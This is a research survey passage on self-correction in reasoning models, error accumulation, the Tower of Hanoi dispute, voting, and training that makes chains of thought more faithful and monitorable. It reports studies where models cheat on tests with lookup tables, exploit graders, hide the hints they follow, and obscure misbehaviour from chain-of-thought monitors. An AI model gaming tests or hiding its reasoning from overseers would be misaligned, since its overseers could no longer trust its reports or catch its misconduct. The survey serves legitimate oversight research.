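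Reasoning models revise within a single chain of thought, and this seems to help mostly before their first full answer. Kang and colleagues found that later passages nearly always kept that answer. *FoE* (2026) reports that in a chain's first solution, 67.1% of the model's responses to its errors were real corrections, and nearly all the rest were "fake" ones. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct outnumbered real corrections. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* suggests a reason. Most of these models' reflection is monitoring, such as restating a condition of the problem, and they rarely identify why an attempt failed.

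Finding an error and fixing it are also different skills. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. When the researchers gave it its own guess about where the error was, it corrected only 15.5%. The strongest model in the test, from DeepSeek, got 94% of the problems right but fixed only 16.7% of its errors. This is probably because a strong model's few remaining errors are on the hardest problems, though the paper calls it a paradox. At those rates, revision would stop improving the DeepSeek model's accuracy if it also spoiled just over 1% of the right answers.

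The best recent evidence that models can correct their own answers without outside feedback comes from *Beyond Output Critique* (2026). In its method, the model works from a more abstract version of the task instead of relying only on criticism of its draft. Accuracy rose over repeated rounds, with most of the gain in the first few. On the same problems, older methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion often turned right answers into wrong ones. So a second pass can help, but a general request to find mistakes is a poor way to prompt one.

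### How errors build up

In a long task, an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s is

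H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that p stays constant. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, completed 15 turns correctly less than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

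The cause could have been the length of the context or the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even when that total was wrong. Very large models did almost perfectly after an error-free history, so length alone hardly affected them, but they made more errors when the history contained more. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

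Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. The scaffold removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to the old answers, so it isn't clear whether training or the cleaner context prevented it. Keeping only the most recent turns helped models without thinking stay accurate for more turns, without any additional training. Asking models to recheck the total each turn worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text used up its context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

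The same problem probably affects agents. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed attempts on three agent tests and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures involved something like self-conditioning, such as repeatedly rewording the same search. They acknowledge that judging such cases is subjective. A scaffold that removes failed attempts from the context may keep the agent from imitating them, but the agent may then try them again.

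Models also differed greatly in how many numbers they could add in one turn when they could reason first. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, argued that reasoning models break down on long problems rather than just making occasional slips. The Apple researchers used four puzzles whose size they could vary. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255.

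On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt didn't help.

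Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, raised three main objections:

- A full list of moves for 13 or more disks would not fit in the 64,000 tokens the models could write.
- The river-crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents share a boat, has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three.
- When asked for a short program that prints the moves, the same kinds of models could nearly always solve the Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a firm result.

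The first two objections were correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version. Models still broke down in the remaining cases, starting at seven to nine disks and at three pairs, a crossing that takes only 11 moves. Lawsen suggests that models chose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain an unfinished list of correct moves, but not a wrong move, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came about 40 moves in. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks, and no model cut its answer short.

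The third objection shows that the models could state the method, which is fairly easy because a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook example. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. The two sides are closer on that point than their papers' titles suggest, and Sinha and colleagues also read the result as a failure to execute a plan.

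A constant error rate per move can't fully explain the results, however, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made errors at different rates on different sizes of the same puzzle. At a constant rate that typically produced a first mistake around move 40, it would have finished the 31-move, five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but it solved that puzzle almost every time. With ten disks it made about 100 correct moves, and with twelve it made fewer than 50.

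On the working-memory view, the models may also have failed partly because they wrote down the moves but not the disks' positions after each one. This is like listing cup swaps without the arrangement after each swap. Lawsen reports that on large puzzles the models went straight to the final list of moves instead of writing out the positions along the way. At each move, they then had to work out where every disk was from all the earlier moves, or follow a remembered pattern.

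The models in this dispute date from early 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and still reports limits. Nobody seems to have published Hanoi scores for the strongest models of late 2026. The Riemann proof shows that work with such a model can produce an error-free argument millions of lines long when a program can check every line. It doesn't show how far the model would get without a checker.

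### A million moves

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning. Each call included the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, but no old mistakes or long history. The model wrote one move and the new positions, which were then used in the next call.

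The program also took a vote on every move. It kept asking until one answer led every other by k votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the vote is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At 99.9% accuracy per call, a small lead makes an enormous difference over the whole puzzle.

| Lead required | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
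|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real contest) | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system made no errors. In their preliminary tests, the error rate per call hardly changed as they added disks. This suggests the earlier models failed because they had to make a long run of moves in one context, not because they had more disks to handle. The comparison isn't exact, since the models were different and each call in this system also wrote down the disks' positions.

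The program discarded any response that was too long or badly formatted, without trying to repair it. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. On such a simple step, a long answer was a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

This experiment tested only execution, on a puzzle that ordinary software can solve in a few lines of code. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into equal steps, which is the hard part of most real projects. They also knew the correct moves in advance and used them to measure error rates and choose the model.

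### When votes share a mistake

Voting makes the more common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. The same formula shows both effects.

| Chance that one answer is right | Lead of 1 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 12% |

These figures assume that all wrong votes go to the same answer. If the wrong votes are split among several answers, the right answer can win with fewer votes. But copies of one model have the same training and prompt, so they often make the same mistake. Extra votes then only make the wrong answer look more certain.

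Even in the Hanoi run, Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. One move took 18 rounds to settle. A single move on which the model usually errs would have ruined the solution, however high the model's average accuracy. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, to make shared mistakes less likely.

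Shared context may also explain why voting improved accuracy only slightly in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 vote on each new total, using about as many tokens as written reasoning would have taken. Every vote in a turn came from the same history, including any mistakes in it.

A scaffold can combine revision with voting by having the model revise several answers separately and then taking a vote on the revised answers. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) points out that this can raise final accuracy even if revision spoils more answers than it fixes, because a correction that appears in many of the revisions can change the result, while a single spoiled answer is outvoted.

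*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 100 school word problems and counted a chain of thought as faithful if the model gave a different answer without it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the faithful share rose from 27% with one chain per problem to 89% with five, then fell to 66% with twenty. Voting can't have made any single chain more faithful, though, because each chain is written before the votes are counted.

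That jump is probably an error in the measurement. All the chains came from the same model, prompt and settings, and so did the direct answers, so the share should have stayed about the same. Claude's reported accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 problems, which suggests some results were missing. GPT-5.2 scored only 78% with one chain on a type of problem where GPT-4 had scored 95.5% in 2023, so the program may often have failed to read the answers correctly. Mehta tested eight changes in accuracy, and only GPT-5.2's rise to 90% with five chains was statistically significant.

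When a scaffold chooses its answer by majority vote among several chains, a reader should treat the chain it displays as just one of those that reached that answer. The displayed chain may contain a good argument for the answer, but it doesn't show how close the vote was or what the losing chains contained.

### Tests, tools and proof checkers

A model that misread a question may well misread it again when it criticises its own answer. A test, a calculator or a proof checker works by a different process, so any errors it makes have little to do with the model's.

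A checker that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one changes the arithmetic. It sets b to zero, as the known answers did in the experiments of 2023, but without anyone having to know the answer first. More attempts can then only help. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GPT-4 solved 5% of the Game of 24 puzzles in one attempt, so this formula predicts 72% after 25 attempts, but Stechly and colleagues measured 42%. The puzzles weren't equally hard, and more attempts help little on those the model has almost no chance of solving, because a checker can only recognise a right answer if the model produces one.

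Few checkers are as complete as the one for the Game of 24. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody tested. If the model also wrote the tests, the program and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding of what the user wanted. A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A person has to check that by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

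Outside checks also test only the result, not the model's explanation of it. Suppose a coding agent writes that a badly formatted date crashed a program, then rewrites the whole function and passes the tests. The tests are good evidence that the new function works on those cases, but the date may have had nothing to do with the crash. To find out, someone would have to undo every change except the date fix and rerun the tests.

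## Can training make written steps more faithful?

Training usually rewards only the final answer, so several groups have tried to make the model derive its answer from its written steps by changing either the training or the scaffold.

### The path through the steps

Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. The prompt can affect the answer through the chain (P → C → A) or directly (P → A). Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, call a chain faithful if the prompt acts only through it, so that

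p(A | P, C) = p(A | C)

If the prompt affects the answer only through the chain, someone who has read the chain would learn nothing more about the answer from the prompt. If a user remarks that 47 × 86 is probably 4,142, and the model writes 3,760 + 282, which is 4,042, but answers 4,142, the remark has affected the answer without passing through the chain.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three requirements, the last two of which resemble Barez and colleagues' completeness and causal relevance:

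- *Sufficiency*: the chain settles the answer, so the uncertainty that remains after reading it, H(A | C), is low.
- *Completeness*: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity*: changing the chain changes the answer.

The one-line chain "The answer is 4,042" can meet all three conditions. The line determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and editing the line changes the answer if the model copies its answer from there. But the model then does the multiplication before it writes the line, so nobody can read the steps. Wang and colleagues warn that forcing a model to answer from the chain alone may produce chains like this, because training has a correct answer to compare against but no single correct chain.

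The definition also doesn't limit how the prompt can affect the chain, so a one-sided argument would still count as faithful even if it never mentioned the professor who influenced it.

### Answering sub-questions separately

An early remedy changed the scaffold without retraining the model. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested *factored decomposition*, in which a model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate context, and then combines the answers. A user's remark in the original prompt can't directly bias the separate answers, though it can still affect how the model splits the question or combines the results.

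On tests with biased prompts, this method looked more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought. Keeping all the sub-questions in one context looked less faithful than an ordinary chain on those tests, but more faithful when the experimenters altered the reasoning. The paper averaged the two kinds of test and ranked the one-context version above ordinary chains, so that ranking depended on how much weight each kind got.

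Using separate contexts also reduced accuracy somewhat. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that couldn't be answered without the original context, such as "When did she die?" with nothing to identify "she".

### Changing what training reinforces

Jia and colleagues kept the usual rewards but tested four changes to how training adjusts the network's weights. In *CoT Gradient*, which worked best overall, only the positions of the written steps contribute directly to the adjustment. Two other methods block the connection from the prompt to the answer during the update, one completely and the other only for the learning signal. The fourth disturbs the network's internal representation of the prompt so that the model learns to rely on it less.

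Gemma 3 1B was first trained on arithmetic problems that came with a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to follow the guess but seldom wrote it in its chain of thought. All four methods made the guessed number appear there more often, and CoT Gradient also improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.

In a second experiment, larger Gemma models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat with a lookup table of test inputs and expected outputs. After ordinary training, their chains described normal debugging and almost never showed the table. Three of the four methods made the table appear in the chain, but the models kept cheating.

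A chain can pass both of these disclosure tests just by stating the answer early. A model that follows the professor gives the guessed number as its answer, so any chain that states the answer contains that number. In one published example, the chain introduces the lookup table as "a corrected version" of the program, and the same table then appears in the answer. Having the table in the chain helps a monitor that reads only the chain, but a person could have found it in the finished program.

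The third experiment is more convincing. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. CoT Gradient and ordinary training led to similar accuracy without hints, and the models followed wrong hints about equally often. But during ordinary training, the model became less likely to disclose the hints it followed, while with CoT Gradient the rate of explicit disclosure held steady. The benefit therefore carried over to an influence absent from training.

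The measures of faithfulness did not always agree. On questions where a hint changed the answer, the rate of disclosing the hint was 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation. Measures based on uncertainty and on gradients (how sensitive the answer is to each token) also ranked Qwen as more faithful. But hiding the chain of thought changed Qwen's answers less, so by that measure it was the less faithful model. With only two models to rank, a measure had a 50% chance of matching the disclosure ranking by luck.

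### Hiding the question

CASE combines training with a restriction on what the model can read when it answers. Wang and colleagues trained models on ordinary worked examples and three altered kinds:

- the same question with a chain that argues for a different answer, which the model must then give
- a question with a misleading remark from an MIT professor, but the original chain and answer
- the original chain and answer with the question removed.

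On the altered examples, the model learned only from the answer, so the training didn't teach it to write false chains. When the trained model answers a multiple-choice question, the program also prevents the answer from attending to the question, so it can attend only to the options and the chain.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on 500 easy science questions. A more faithful model should score higher in the third and fourth columns and lower in the last.

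| Method | Accuracy | Answer changed when dots replaced the chain | Answer changed with a different chain | Answer changed with a different question, same chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither part | 92.2% | 4.2% | 96.2% | 35.8% |
| training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 99.4% | 23.0% |
| blocking only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 96.8% | 1.8% |
| both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 97.6% | 0.2% |

Nearly all the improvement on the dots test came from the blocking. A model that can read neither the question nor a chain has little besides the answer options to base its answer on, so its answers are bound to change. The improvement is therefore very little evidence about whether the model learned to use its steps.

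Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four question sets, CASE raised a combined faithfulness score by an average of 37% over the best rival method, with about the same accuracy. But the combined score can hide opposite trends. On true-or-false questions, Wang and colleagues varied how much of the question they hid from Llama:

| Share of question hidden | Answer changed, dots | Answer changed, different chain | Answer changed, different question |
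|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.6% | 99.2% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 85.2% | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 74.6% | 65.0% |

As they hid more, the model looked more faithful on the dots test and less faithful on the other two. The 95% is also suspiciously high for questions with two possible answers. As with o4-mini's reviews, many runs probably returned no readable answer.

Blocking attention doesn't fully close the direct path either. The model computes its internal vectors at the chain's positions while it can still read the question, so those vectors can carry a user's remark that the written steps leave out. Under Wang and colleagues' approach, this counts as influence through the chain, although a reader can't see it.

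### Matching the stated reason to behaviour

A chain that gives a reason also implies what the model would do if the facts were different. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training on this in the position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. Suppose a model recommends a treatment and writes that the patient's age decided it. The trainer changes the age and runs the model again. A score φ is 0 if the chain explains the difference between the two cases and −1 if it doesn't. Training then maximises

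L + λ × (average φ)

where L is the ordinary training objective and λ sets the weight of consistency.

A chain that only states the answer should fail this test because it gives no reason to check. But changing the age can't reveal that a user's remark also mattered, so the trainer still has to think of the right changes. A model could also become consistent by changing its decisions to fit its explanations or, as Pres and colleagues warn, by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users.

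Jia and colleagues describe a related method from Hase and Potts, *counterfactual simulation training*, which rewards a model's chains of thought when they help a second model predict what the first will do on altered inputs. They report no experiment of their own on chains of thought.

### Rewarding informative steps

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a chain for making the model's own output easier to predict. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output. Before an adjustment for length, the reward for output oᵢ is

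ln p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))

Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 20% after each of the others. The average is 35%, and the reward is ln(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero. Stating the answer therefore adds no reward when every chain reaches the same answer, but it can when the answers differ.

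Researchers trained small Qwen models on three tasks that allowed cheating. In the mathematics task, for example, the grader accepted any negative number. On two of the tasks, the chains of thought became less informative about cheating even when the reward depended only on the task, and an extra reward for looking honest to a monitor made them less informative still. Penalising what a chain says can remove the statement without changing the behaviour. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only on outputs can also make chains look safe.

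Adding the reward for informative chains reduced cheating and helped the monitor. A judge model rated how much of the reasoning behind the output each chain contained, from 0 to 4. Adding this reward to the task and monitor rewards raised the rating from 1.67 to 2.60 on programming and from 0.97 to 2.47 on translating mathematics into Lean, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 on the mathematics problems. Readability ratings were close to 4 throughout, so some chains were very easy to read but left out most of the reasoning.

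To test whether a model would exploit the reward, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B how the grading worked. When they said that the grader favored predictable answers, the share of chains containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the informativeness score rose from 0.051 to 0.064. They conclude that the difference in score is not meaningful, but it is about as large as the one between training on this reward and training on correct answers alone (0.051 against 0.039).

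*Monitorability Is Trainable* turns the same idea into a separate stage of training, without labels or a monitor. The method concentrates on the least informative chains and penalises changes in which outputs follow a given chain, to discourage a private code. It helped with two models that other training had taught to hide misbehaviour:

| Model and misbehaviour | How often, before and after | Caught by a monitor, before and after |
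|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, cheating on programming tests | 86.3%, 26.6% | 1.4%, 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, denying product defects | 55.6%, 24.5% | 39.5%, 93.1% |

Longer chains don't explain the programming result, because a reward for length alone raised detection to only 3.9%. Copied answers don't explain the gains either, since removing them hardly affected the monitor's results. But much of the improvement came from the models behaving better rather than from more honest disclosure of the same behaviour.

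In both settings, cutting the chain short also affected the output more after training. In three tests of harmful requests with a small R1 distillation, a monitor's balanced accuracy rose by 5 to 11 percentage points after training, but the chain's measured influence on the answer did not increase. The monitor did better partly because the model less often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then didn't follow it.

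*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found a similar mismatch after ordinary reinforcement learning. Models with more monitorable chains attended more to the prompt, and their answers often attended less to the reasoning. Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues were trying to produce the opposite pattern, though attention is only a rough guide to influence.

### What a convincing demonstration would need

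To test whether training makes written steps more faithful, researchers would need to train a model without hints, then plant influences, including kinds nobody considered during training, whose effects they can measure by removing them. The chain of thought should name the influence in words. Before scoring it, the researchers should delete every sentence that states the answer, so that copying earns no credit. They should also compare cases where the model makes the same decision before and after training, to separate better disclosure from better behaviour.

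Tests of whether the model uses its written steps should differ from the training objective, and they should let the model read the whole prompt, as in ordinary use. A long series of cup swaps could be used to check these tests. If a model can solve the series only by writing down the arrangements, a test that finds those steps unimportant is not measuring whether the model uses them.

The experiments so far used models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, most of them at the small end. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether its gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring, especially as models get better at solving problems without written steps.
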